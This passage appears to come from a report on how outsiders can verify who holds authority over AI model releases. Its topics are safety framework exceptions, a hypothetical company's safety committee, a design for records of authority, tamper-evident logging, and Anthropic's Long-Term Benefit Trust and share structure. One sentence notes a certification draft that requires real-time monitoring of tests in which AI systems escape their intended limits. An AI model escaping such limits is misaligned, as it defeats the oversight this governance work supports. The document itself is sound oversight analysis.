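Exceptions deserve a separate search, and they often appear in footnotes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows, in a footnote, low-risk external deployments, such as to a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. Another common exception concerns competitors. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall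 risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic instead requires more scrutiny in such cases. Its board and its trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the lower relative risk of its own models plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

Governance documents may not show the pressure that staff and investors can exert, such as the reaction that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023. The examiner can still look for contracts that would make stopping expensive, such as Calder's delivery promise to its large customer, a loan that falls due if a founder leaves, or a sale of employees' shares that depends on a product launch.

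### Showing that nothing is missing

A single document can prove that a power exists, but proving that no other document cancels it requires knowing every document. The examiner has only those that someone produced or that a search turned up. If Calder's chief executive had once signed a letter promising an investor that the company would never delay a release by more than thirty days, for example, the examiner could not learn this from the charter.

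Financial auditors have the same difficulty with hidden sales terms and debts. One of several ways they reduce it is to ask management for written representations, which are signed statements that, for example, the company has handed over every relevant agreement. International auditing standards require these statements but do not accept them as sufficient evidence on their own. They are useful because an officer who had merely failed to mention the investor's letter would now have to lie in writing to keep it hidden.

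Auditors also search company registries, securities filings and court records, and write directly to the other parties, so that they don't rely only on management. An examiner could ask each of Calder's large investors and customers whether it has any agreement, written or oral, that affects when Calder releases a model. Interviews, especially with former committee members and the lawyers who drafted the contracts, can reveal unwritten arrangements.

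A company's own procedures can give an examiner more evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, must review major contracts for consistency with that policy, so an examiner could ask for a list of the contracts reviewed and compare it with the finance department's list. Anthropic also promises that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists, which makes interviews with former employees more informative. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) describes protocols for four outside organisations that examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. These protocols also cover discussions with employees and attestation.

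Suppose 10 of 100 companies like Calder have a hidden agreement that cancels the committee's power, and that half of them disclose it when asked to sign a representation. Suppose also that searches find 30 per cent of the remaining agreements, and interviews find 40 per cent of those the searches missed. About 2 agreements would stay hidden among the 92 companies that pass, so the risk that a company has one falls from 10 per cent before the checks to a little over 2 per cent after it passes. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If the lawyer who drafted the investor's letter also compiled the list of contracts and sat in on the interviews, that lawyer's silence could defeat all three checks.

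Calder could make the examiner's task easier by amending its certificate to bar unpublished contracts from limiting the committee's power. An unpublished promise that contradicted the certificate would then be unenforceable against the company under Delaware law. The investor could still override the committee in practice by threatening not to fund Calder again. An examiner should state exactly what the search covered and when, because Calder could sign a new agreement the next day.

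### Formal and real authority

Even a complete set of documents shows only who is entitled to decide. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called this formal authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), and distinguished it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal holds the formal right to decide, and an agent works for the principal. Each can spend effort to learn which project is best. A principal who learns this chooses the project. An uninformed principal does better to accept the agent's proposal than to pick blindly, since some projects are disastrous. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead.

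Let *E* be the chance that the principal becomes informed and *e* the chance that the agent does. The agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. At Calder, the committee is the principal and its managers are the agent. If the committee becomes informed in 20 per cent of cases and the managers in 90 per cent, the managers effectively decide 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although the charter gives every decision to the committee. This may be why the committee approved all eleven releases.

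Whether that is harmful depends on how often the managers and the committee want the same thing. Suppose the committee values a decision at 1 if it would have made the same one with full information, and at 0 otherwise. If the managers' preferred choice matches the committee's 90 per cent of the time, the expected value is 0.85 (0.2 + 0.72 × 0.9). If it matches only 50 per cent of the time, perhaps because the managers' bonuses depend on the release date, the expected value is 0.56.

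In the model, giving the committee more information leaves the manager with less reason to investigate. If *E* rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the chance that a well-informed manager's proposal decides the matter falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The weaker incentive matters less for tests that the safety framework requires anyway, but it could matter more for problems that nobody told the staff to look for, such as unexplained network traffic.

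The model also omits managers' control over information, which makes matters worse at an AI company. Calder's managers can choose which test results to put in the committee's papers, so the committee may wrongly believe it is well informed. To measure real authority, the examiner should ask what the committee learns from anyone other than the managers. At Anthropic, internal experts draft each risk report, and the board and the trust normally receive it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The trust also gets regular briefings from the company, but its power to request an outside review could bring it information that management did not select. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports, but they come from the executives whose decisions it reviews.

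### Who decides on a release

The main developers' safety frameworks differ most in how clearly they identify the person who decides.

| Framework | Who decides on release | Who can overrule | Who approves changes to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve when relative risk plays a major role | Board, in consultation with the trust |
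| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Chief executive or a designated person | Board may reverse the decision | Chief executive or a designated person, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "We", in the rules on accepting risk | Those rules do not specify anyone | The company reviews it periodically |

Anthropic's board could also order a stop in an ordinary case, even though the framework does not require its approval, because Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company. The table therefore understates what boards may do, but it shows fairly well who acts if they do nothing, which at both Anthropic and OpenAI is the chief executive.

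Google is harder to assess because an outsider who wanted to show that it had broken its rules would have to dispute judgements that the rules leave to Google. Its 2025 update said that an "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews the safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, before general release (Google DeepMind (2025)). The 2026 edition added a section on governance, but the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found it thin, with Google still relying on internal judgement and facing limited external accountability. The 2026 rules also let Google accept a model's security if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities.

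METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Meta's and xAI's 2025 policies were no more precise than Google's. Meta's left approval to an unnamed leadership team, and xAI's assigned owners to particular risks.

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. It has promised to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Google reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more. OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. California requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish under its law, so this document carries more legal weight than the Preparedness Framework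 alone. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in California and an Irish subsidiary responsible in the EU, where the subsidiary's own board oversees the risks. For more detail on deployment decisions, however, it refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August. That appendix gives the chief executive the final say.

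## What a structured record of authority must contain

An examiner traces the authority of Calder's safety committee and finds that the charter covers only public releases of new models and that the board can dissolve the committee. If these findings stay in the examiner's notes, an insurer with the same questions has to repeat the work, and a regulator comparing Calder with twenty other companies has to read a differently organised set of notes for each one. A structured record avoids this by putting the findings in fixed fields that people or programs can compare, query and check.

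### Working out the fields

A record of authority should contain the fields a stranger would need to find the instrument, see whether it is in force today, identify who asserted the claim, and see what has been checked, without contacting the record's author.

The stranger needs the instrument's title, version and clause number to find it, because "Calder's governance documents" could mean several hundred pages. The holder, power, object and conditions from the restated claim should each have a separate field, because a single free-text field would make the website's error about "any release" harder to spot. The holder field should name a body or an office, not a person, because members change.

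To see whether the power is in force, the stranger needs its start date, its end date and a list of overrides. An override is itself an authority relation with a holder, a voting threshold and an instrument, so it is simplest to give each one its own record and link it to the record of the power it overrides. If Calder's founders sold shares and fell from 60 to 45 per cent of the votes, the examiner would correct the founders' record once, and readers of every linked record would see the change.

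The record must give two dates for each change in authority: when the change took effect and when the examiner recorded it. For example, the board might narrow the charter on 1 March, Calder might release a model on 10 March, and the examiner might hear of the amendment on 20 March. A lawyer who asks whether the committee had power over that release needs the date the amendment took effect. An insurer who has to explain why it offered cover on 10 March needs the date the examiner recorded the amendment. Database designers call a record that keeps both dates bi-temporal. In an early draft of its data standard, Open Ownership, an organisation that works on transparency about who owns and controls companies, gave this as one reason to treat its records as claims made at particular times. Open Ownership also expected that any dataset might contain conflicting claims.

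The stranger also needs to know where each claim comes from. If Calder's general counsel asserts that the committee has a power, the examiner writes this down and a database publishes it, the record should name all three and the source on which the assertion rests. Open Ownership's *Schema reference*, the specification of its current standard, has separate codes for a company's declaration about itself, an official register, a third party and original research. A publisher can add the code "verified" if the information has been through a verification process, which the publisher must describe.

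The record needs fields for the method, date and result of each check, and for evidence of use. Morgan (2026) proposed layered controls for companies that run AI systems and recommended attaching "evidence hooks" to each control, which specify the logs, reports or other material that would show the control works. Each control also needs an owner, a verification procedure and a schedule. At Calder, the hook for the committee's power could list the dated committee papers, the signed votes and the engineers' release log, and the company secretary could collect them after each vote. Because Calder would have chosen this material in advance, it could not pick whichever document looked best after a bad release.

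Morgan drew the scheme from existing literature and did not test it in a real organisation. The scheme has three possible results: supported, partially supported and unsupported. "Unsupported" is ambiguous because it could mean that the evidence contradicts a control or that nobody has produced any evidence for it.

### Separate values for "no", "unknown" and "not disclosed"

Blank fields are ambiguous in the same way. If the examiner leaves the field for private agreements empty, a reader cannot tell whether the examiner searched and found none, did not search, or asked Calder and got no answer. The field therefore needs at least three values besides "yes". "No" means the examiner looked and found none, and the method field records where they looked. "Unknown" means nobody has established the answer. "Not disclosed" means someone has the answer and is withholding it.

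Recording "no", "unknown" and "not disclosed" as separate values makes a large difference when someone counts records. Suppose a regulator asks whether private agreements limit the safety committees of 100 developers, and the answers are 10 "yes", 40 "no", 20 "unknown" and 30 "not disclosed". If the regulator's database can store only "yes" or a blank, 90 committees appear to be free of such agreements. With separate values, the regulator can see that the real number is between 40 and 90, and that it should press 30 developers for an answer and pay for a better search at 20 others.

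Company registers already distinguish between reasons for missing information. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the worldwide system of codes that identify companies in financial transactions. A company with such a code must report its parent or give a reason for not doing so. The reasons listed in GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* specification include that natural persons control the company, that no known person controls it, and that the information is not public. Open Ownership similarly distinguishes an interest whose nature is unknown from one whose nature the publisher knows but has not published.

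GLEIF's register used to have five codes for secrecy, which distinguished, for example, a legal bar on disclosure from a parent's failure to consent. Since March 2022 it has used a single code, "non-public". This is easier to use, but readers can no longer tell whether a company is legally barred from disclosing its parent or prefers not to. A record of authority should keep the reason for secrecy, because a regulator can often overcome a preference for secrecy by offering to read a document in confidence.

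Programs that read the records have to preserve the distinction too. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for evidence about decisions on running AI systems, leaves missing, invalid and conflicting evidence visible so that it is never implicitly treated as a pass.

### Calder's record, filled in

Here is a record of the committee's authority, with invented dates and clause numbers.

| Field | Entry |
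|---|---|
| Record | CAL-007, version 3; replaces version 2 |
| Holder | Safety committee of Calder AI's board (three directors) |
| Power | To withhold approval |
| Object | Public release of a new model. Updates to existing models: no. Use by Calder's own staff: no |
| Condition | Majority of the three members. Effect of not voting: charter has no rule |
| Instrument and clause | Safety committee charter, version 1, clause 4.2 |
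| Authority for the instrument | Bylaws, article 3, which lets the board form committees |
| In force from | 18 November 2024 |
| In force until | No end date |
| Overrides | Majority of the board can amend the charter or dissolve the committee (CAL-003). Founders, with 60 per cent of votes, can replace the board (CAL-001). Private agreement limiting the power: unknown |
| Asserted by | Calder's general counsel, in a signed letter dated 2 November 2026 |
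| Source | Full charter and bylaws, and the minutes of the board meeting that adopted the charter |
| Method | Examiner read all three documents and wrote to Calder's twelve largest investors and customers about private agreements; nine replied, and none reported one |
| Date of check | 16 November 2026 |
| Next check due | 16 May 2027, or within a week of any change to the charter |
| Result | Power over new public releases: confirmed. "Our safety committee can stop any release": contradicted by clause 4.2 |
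| Evidence of use | Minutes of nine meetings: eleven approvals, no refusals. One informal objection, in March 2026, which led to two months of retraining |

An insurer covering a customer against faults in a model update can stop reading at the object field, because the committee has no power over updates. An investor worried about private agreements can see that the examiner heard nothing from three of the twelve investors and customers. If the examiner had entered only "no", nobody would know to follow up with those three.

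The result field gives separate answers for the power and for the website's sentence, because a single verdict such as "mostly confirmed" would have combined a true statement with a false one. Evidence of use has its own field because the committee would have the same legal power if it had never met. AIREP similarly has separate families of evidence for a decision, the control applied, what the system then did and the observed effect, so that proof of one is not mistaken for proof of another. For Calder, a signed vote to refuse a release would be evidence of a decision, but the engineers' log would have to show that the model stayed offline.

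### Three ways a record can fail

Each entry in the record must cite its source. Suppose a database contains only the entry "Calder's safety committee can withhold approval of new models: confirmed". Even if the entry is correct, a reader cannot tell whether it was a lucky guess, and when Calder's board amends the charter, the database's maintainers will not know that the entry depended on it. Adding "charter, clause 4.2" would fix both problems.

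A record can also become outdated. Two weeks after the examiner's check on 16 November, the board might amend the charter to let the chief executive approve a release alone whenever a rival has already released a comparable model. The record would still show "confirmed". If boards change 10 per cent of such charters every six months, a record has a 90 per cent chance of being current after six months but only a 66 per cent chance after two years (0.9⁴). Readers can make this adjustment only if the record includes the date of the check.

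An expiry date makes it harder to overlook that a record may be out of date. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* specification for parent companies includes the date by which a company must next certify the relationship. A record that misses the date is marked "lapsed", meaning that nobody confirmed the relationship on time, though it may still exist. A fixed date alone is too slow for AI companies, some of which have revised their safety frameworks several times in a year, so Calder's record also requires a new check whenever the charter changes.

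The third defect arises when several records depend on one press release. Calder announces its committee, a news site reports the announcement, an encyclopedia cites the news site, and a governance database cites the encyclopedia. All four records repeat a statement that Calder would have published whether or not the committee had real power, so an analyst who was 60 per cent confident that the power was real should stay at 60 per cent. Treating the records as four independent findings, each twice as likely if the power was real as if it was not, would wrongly raise that confidence to 96 per cent. To expose this dependence, the source field must identify where the information originated as well as where the recorder read it.

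The Longterm Wiki, a public reference site that checks its entries against sources, illustrates these problems. Its page *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* has a verdict of "partial", a score of 85 per cent, the number of checks (one), the date of the check and an explanation that quotes the source. This is much more than most reference sites offer. However, the page's three sentences contain at least seven claims, including the trust's legal form, its founding year, the type of shares it holds and the trustees' lack of financial interest, and a single score cannot show which of them fell short. It is also unclear whether 85 per cent measures how much of the text the source supported or how sure the checker was.

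The check is dated "4/7/2026", which is 7 April to an American and 4 July to most Europeans. Open Ownership prevents this confusion by requiring the order year, month, day. The page lists no later check, so the verdict is at least five months old. The source for this entry and several others on the wiki is the company's own announcement, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from September 2023. The checker took the announcement's date as confirmation that the trust was established in 2023, but the date shows only that the company was describing the trust by then. The wiki has confirmed how Anthropic described its trust, which is weaker than confirming what the trust's legal documents contain.

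### What existing formats can already express

Designers of a record for AI developers could borrow most of its fields from existing formats built for other purposes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published two of these formats.

The first concerns provenance, or where information came from. In Moreau and Missier's *PROV-DM* (2013), the W3C's model for provenance, an entity is a thing such as a document, an activity is something that happens over time, and an agent is someone who bears responsibility. A designer can record that one document was derived from another, which would show that the four records about Calder all go back to one press release. The model can also describe where a provenance record itself came from. In one of its examples, Bob records how the first version of a report came about, Alice records the second, and someone else merges their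 accounts. Readers can still trace each part of the merged account to Bob or Alice.

PROV-DM can also represent delegation, in which one agent acts on behalf of another. In its example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for the head of a department, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the model does not specify "who bears responsibility and to what degree", which is the main question for a record of authority. The model names its relations in the past tense because it describes what has happened "as opposed to what may or will happen". It could represent the committee's eleven approvals very well, with the charter as the plan the members followed, but it has no standard way to express a power to refuse that the committee has never used.

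The W3C's Organization Ontology, a vocabulary for describing organisations, covers units, posts, the people who hold them, and who reports to whom. A post can exist while nobody holds it, so the vocabulary can represent a vacant committee seat. But its scope is roughly that of an organisation chart, and the W3C warns that it does not fully represent control structures or flows of accountability. At Calder, it would show that the safety committee belongs to the board and who sits on it, but not that the committee can withhold approval of a model or that the board can dissolve the committee. The W3C leaves these matters to extensions and expects users to handle most changes over time by other means.

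Open Ownership's Beneficial Ownership Data Standard comes closest to what is needed, because it was designed to expose control that shareholdings alone would not reveal. Its list of interests includes the right to appoint the board, control through company rules, and conditional contractual rights. Each interest can have start and end dates, and publishers mark each record as new, updated or closed. However, the standard only covers control over a legal entity or similar body, so a publisher could record that the founders control Calder, but not that the committee controls Calder's releases. A board committee also fits poorly as the holder of an interest, because it is neither a separate legal entity nor an arrangement between owners. Publishers can use a general code for "other influence or control" and add details, but a program could not compare what different publishers wrote there.

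GLEIF's data on parent companies has the best fields for checking. Each relationship has one of three published grades, depending on whether the information came mainly from the company, other sources partly support it, or a key document such as a consolidated financial statement explicitly confirms it. The record also identifies the type of document used. But GLEIF defines a parent as a company that includes another's results in its own accounts. Calder's founders are people, so Calder would report an exception instead of a parent, and its committee would not appear. A trust that elected most of a company's directors would not appear as its parent either, unless it also consolidated the company's accounts.

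| Field needed | Existing format that could supply it | What a designer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | W3C's Organization Ontology, for posts and members | A type for board committees with decision rights |
| Power and object | Open Ownership, for control over a company | Codes for approving, delaying or stopping training, internal use, release and updates |
| Dates | Open Ownership and GLEIF | Little |
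| Overrides | None of the four | Links to the records of whoever can amend, cancel or bypass the power |
| Asserter and source | Open Ownership, with PROV-DM for chains of sources | Clause numbers |
| Method, date and result of check | GLEIF | A separate result for each claim |
| Evidence of use | PROV-DM, for past decisions | A link from each decision to the power that permitted it |

Overrides are the largest gap and, for Calder, the most important entry in the record. Someone who read only the charter would think the committee far more secure than it is.

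### Proving that nobody changed a record later

Even a well-designed record is of limited value if Calder can quietly rewrite it after an accident. Cryptography can prevent this in four steps. For example, the company secretary might want to preserve the minutes of the committee's March meeting.

1. **Hashing.** The secretary runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the minutes gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.
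2. **Signing.** The secretary uses a secret digital key to sign the code. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from the secret key and belongs to this exact file.
3. **Timestamping.** The secretary sends the code to an independent timestamping authority, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it.
4. **Logging.** The secretary adds the entry to an append-only log, in which each entry also contains the hash of the one before it.

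The timestamping procedure is an established internet standard. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams et al., 2001) calls the result a "proof-of-existence", meaning evidence that the data existed before a particular time. The manual for OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography toolkit, explains how to request a timestamp. Calder sends only the hash, so the timestamping authority never sees the minutes.

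Timestamps alone would not stop the secretary from writing two versions of the minutes in March, one in which the committee objects and another in which it approves, and timestamping both. Calder could later produce whichever one suited it. The log makes this harder. Every entry contains the hash of the previous one, so changing entry 40 would change the hashes of all later entries. If Calder publishes the newest hash each day and outsiders keep copies, they will notice a change to any earlier entry. They can also count the entries, and Calder would have to explain two sets of minutes for one meeting.

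Calder might still keep two complete logs and show one to regulators and the other to investors, which specialists call equivocation. Regulators and investors can detect it by comparing the hashes they hold. Independent services that register signed statements can do part of this work. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general design for such services. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in June 2026.

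These methods also let Calder keep its minutes private. It can publish only their hashes in March and show the minutes to a regulator in September, and the regulator can confirm that the text is unchanged. Short entries need more protection because outsiders can guess them. If Calder published the hash of the answer to "How many members objected?", anyone could hash 0, 1, 2 and 3 and see which one matched. Calder can prevent this by adding a long random number, known as a salt, to the answer before hashing it. It then gives the regulator both the answer and the salt.

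A valid hash, signature and timestamp show that a record existed by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was true or complete. The secretary could write false minutes, and all three would still be valid. The committee could settle a difficult question by telephone and leave nothing to hash. A thief with the secret key could sign in the secretary's name. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies similar methods to logs of what AI agents did, acknowledges that outsiders must still trust the signing key and the process that captured the evidence, though they need not trust the place that stores it.

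### The Internet-Drafts of August 2026

Two proposals published in August 2026 would apply these techniques to AI governance. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals can submit to the IETF and that lapse after six months unless replaced. The IETF has not adopted either one, and both expire in February 2027.

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) notes that companies typically describe their AI systems in spreadsheets and questionnaires, which they can revise after an incident. The draft proposes an append-only register with five types of record.

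| Record type | What it holds | How Calder could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI System Record | One system's purpose, status, model, human oversight and accountable role | To identify the exact system that the committee approved |
| Governance Event Record | A revision, evaluation, incident, suspension, return to service or withdrawal | To show when a stop took effect |
| Register Completeness Attestation | What the register is supposed to cover, how the company looks for missing systems, and known gaps | To state whether models used only by staff are included |
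| Erasure Record | Notice that the company destroyed the text and salt behind a hidden field | To delete sensitive text without breaking the log |
| Selective Disclosure Response | Chosen fields, opened for one named recipient | To show a regulator one answer without publishing the rest |

A checker has to confirm the record's signature, the unbroken chain of entries, the record's place in the log, the outside timestamp and any fields the company has opened. The checker must then apply later revisions to find the current position. Reilly does not let a checker call a record verified if the timestamp check fails, because the dates would then depend on the company's word.

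The register describes systems in service, so a model still in training has no obvious place in it. Its human oversight field records whether a person supervises the system's actions, not who may order the company to withdraw the system. A suspension entry has no dedicated field for who ordered the suspension or under which instrument. Calder could add fields for both, because Reilly requires software to accept unfamiliar fields and include them in the hashes. But companies would probably name these fields differently, which would make their records difficult to compare again.

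Reilly acknowledges that the register cannot catch a determined liar, but says it can make the lie "fixed in time and attributable". Reilly thinks the most likely failure is that people will mistake a verified register for a well-governed system, and recommends that software reporting the results avoid words such as "compliant", "approved" and "safe".

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a certificate instead of a register. Hillier works for Certisyn, a company in this business. An approved issuer would compare an organisation's claims with evidence in eight areas, including its inventory of AI systems, access controls, logging and incident response. Each area would receive one of three grades. "Documented" requires at least three months of evidence that policies and responsible owners exist, "Operational" requires six months of evidence that people carry out the policies, and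 "Adversarial-ready" requires twelve months of evidence, plus evidence that the controls withstand attack. The overall grade would normally be the lowest of the eight, so an organisation could not offset weak incident response with good paperwork.

The distinction between documented and operational controls would suit Calder's committee, but none of the eight areas covers who may stop a release or who can overrule them. Hillier promises that the same claims and evidence will always produce the same certificate, but the draft omits the scoring method, so an outsider could not reproduce a grade. The draft does add a requirement about tests in which AI systems escape their intended limits. To earn the highest grade, a company would have to monitor those limits in real time and record any escape as an incident.

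A third proposal, *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), extends OSCAL, a US government format for recording security checks, with 16 properties for AI. The researchers tried it on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. Their software recorded the results in a standard form and generated a plan for fixing the problem when a check failed. One author founded the company that maintains the software. The approach works for tests that a program can run on a model, but a person still has to read a charter to find out who holds a power.

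None of these proposals can reveal a system that a company never recorded. Reilly's attestation at least makes the company specify in advance what the register covers and how the company searches for omissions, so that a missing system contradicts a signed statement. Reilly also suggests checking the register against independent evidence, such as supplier payments, network traffic and lists of applications that staff can log in to. An examiner of Calder could start with its public price list. If the list shows thirteen new models since the committee began work and the register holds eleven approvals, the examiner should ask who approved the other two.

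## Worked example: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Since 2023 Anthropic has told the public that an independent trust will choose most of its directors. This claim is like the one on Calder's website, but an outsider can test this one against real documents: a company announcement, an account by the lawyers who helped design the trust, several versions of the certificate of incorporation, and a prospectus. These appeared over three years, and each one changed what an outsider could confirm.

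### The announcement of September 2023

Anthropic described the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. An earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, had been in Anthropic's investment documents since 2021. The Trust received a new class of shares, Class T, that let it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect would rise as the company passed certain dates and fundraising milestones, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

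Anthropic's case for the Trust starts with the fact that in an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and many directors receive shares as pay. AI could have large externalities, harming or benefiting people who never buy anything from the company. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not let those people remove a director who ignores them. Under the Trust, trustees with no stake in the profits would instead choose most directors. The company expected the Trust to stay out of daily business and concentrate on long-range questions, such as whether managers have an incentive to test a model for catastrophic risks rather than rush it to market.

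Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but under "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would increase as the Trust's power grew. Anthropic's announcement did not include the percentages.

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, who had advised Anthropic as outside counsel, published a fuller account. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The trustees could request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company could refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. The company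 could enforce the Trust's terms, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough.

The lawyers listed three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. Until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on one with the directors. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could amend it alone, which the lawyers defended as a safeguard against the trustees' own actions.

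In 2023, outsiders knew the outline of the design from the company and its lawyers. Anyone could order the certificate of incorporation from Delaware, but the Trust Agreement, which governs the trustees, was private.

### What the certificate settled in 2024

The Trust was slow to use its power to elect directors. In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust elected one of the five directors. Anthropic had planned for the first Trust-elected director to join in 2023, but it did not announce one until May 2024.

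Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless, because shareholders could apparently override it and outsiders could not see how easily. In June he obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and its earlier versions from Delaware and reported what they contained (Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*). Others can check his quotations against the copies, which Willison (2026) found in a folder that Stein-Perlman had shared. The copies also show that the company's public purpose changed from developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to developing it for "the long term benefit of humanity" later.

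The certificate gave the missing percentages. Shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers in two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect three of the five directors.

| Period | Route 1: each group votes separately | Route 2: all voting shares together |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of the Series A preferred shares, and of the other voting preferred shares | 75 per cent |
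| From November 2025 | 75 per cent of the founders' voting common shares, 50 per cent of the Series A preferred shares, and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred shares | 85 per cent |

Preferred shares are the kind private investors usually buy, and Series A was an early funding round. Class T votes do not count in either route.

The first route can be much easier than the second. Suppose the founders hold 40 of every 100 votes, Series A investors 10, other voting preferred shareholders 30, and holders of other common shares 20. Before November 2025, the first route needed just over 40 votes (20 + 5 + 15). After that it needed 57.5 (30 + 5 + 22.5), still far below 85. But it always required founders' votes, so outside investors could not use it alone. The certificate therefore protected the Trust better against investors acting alone than against founders and investors acting together.

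Three-quarters of the board also had to approve such a change, which meant four directors out of five. Once the Trust had filled two seats, the other three directors needed the vote of at least one Trust appointee to pass an amendment. Stein-Perlman noticed another clause that seemed to bar the company from weakening the Trust while the Class T shares existed, but he suspected that he had misread it.

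The Trust Agreement might still have contained an easier way to override the trustees. Morley and his co-authors had written that the agreement, the certificate and the other key contracts all used the same amendment procedures. If so, the certificate's thresholds would apply to the agreement too, but only someone who had read the agreement could confirm this. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description of its failsafe matched the certificate's two routes so poorly that it might refer to different rules in the agreement.

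He later softened part of his criticism. An independent person told him that the enforcement clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this. He also tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable after trying to work out who held the voting shares, which he could not fully determine from public information. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let an independent person read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

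### The seats the Trust has filled

By late 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the Trust had appointed three or four directors, depending on how one counts Chris Liddell.

| Director | Appointment announced | Did Anthropic credit the Trust? | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Yes | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Yes | Lead independent director |
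| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | No | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Yes | Safety and risk committee |

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), attributes Liddell's seat to the Trust. It matches each director to a seat using the certificate that Anthropic amended in September. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, so Liddell had to hold one of them.

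On that count, the Trust's directors became a majority in April 2026, with four of the seven seats. This was well within the four years Anthropic had promised, but 17 months after the Trust gained the right to a majority. The majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May and left three directors from the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, so for more than four months it had the right to appoint a majority of the board but did not have one. The certificate lets the chief executive break a tied vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter, so Dario Amodei's vote would usually have decided any question on which the board was evenly divided.

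loops also found signs of two private contracts. One clause in the certificate refers to the Trust's entry into a Voting Agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in a certain way. An Investors' Rights Agreement probably gives some powers to the director elected by preferred shareholders. An earlier certificate had required the approval of either that director or 61 per cent of the board for certain matters listed in a secret agreement.

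### The prospectus of October 2026

Anthropic gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and filed it publicly on 26 October. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
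| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders set up | 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of all other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The single Class F share carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that other shareholders can cast on a general matter, or about 50.1 per cent of the total. Its voting strength adjusts automatically, so selling more Class A shares cannot dilute it. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can direct it (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). If the founders can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's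 IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Wise (2026) concluded in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote the founders. They also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, including some options, which widens their margin.

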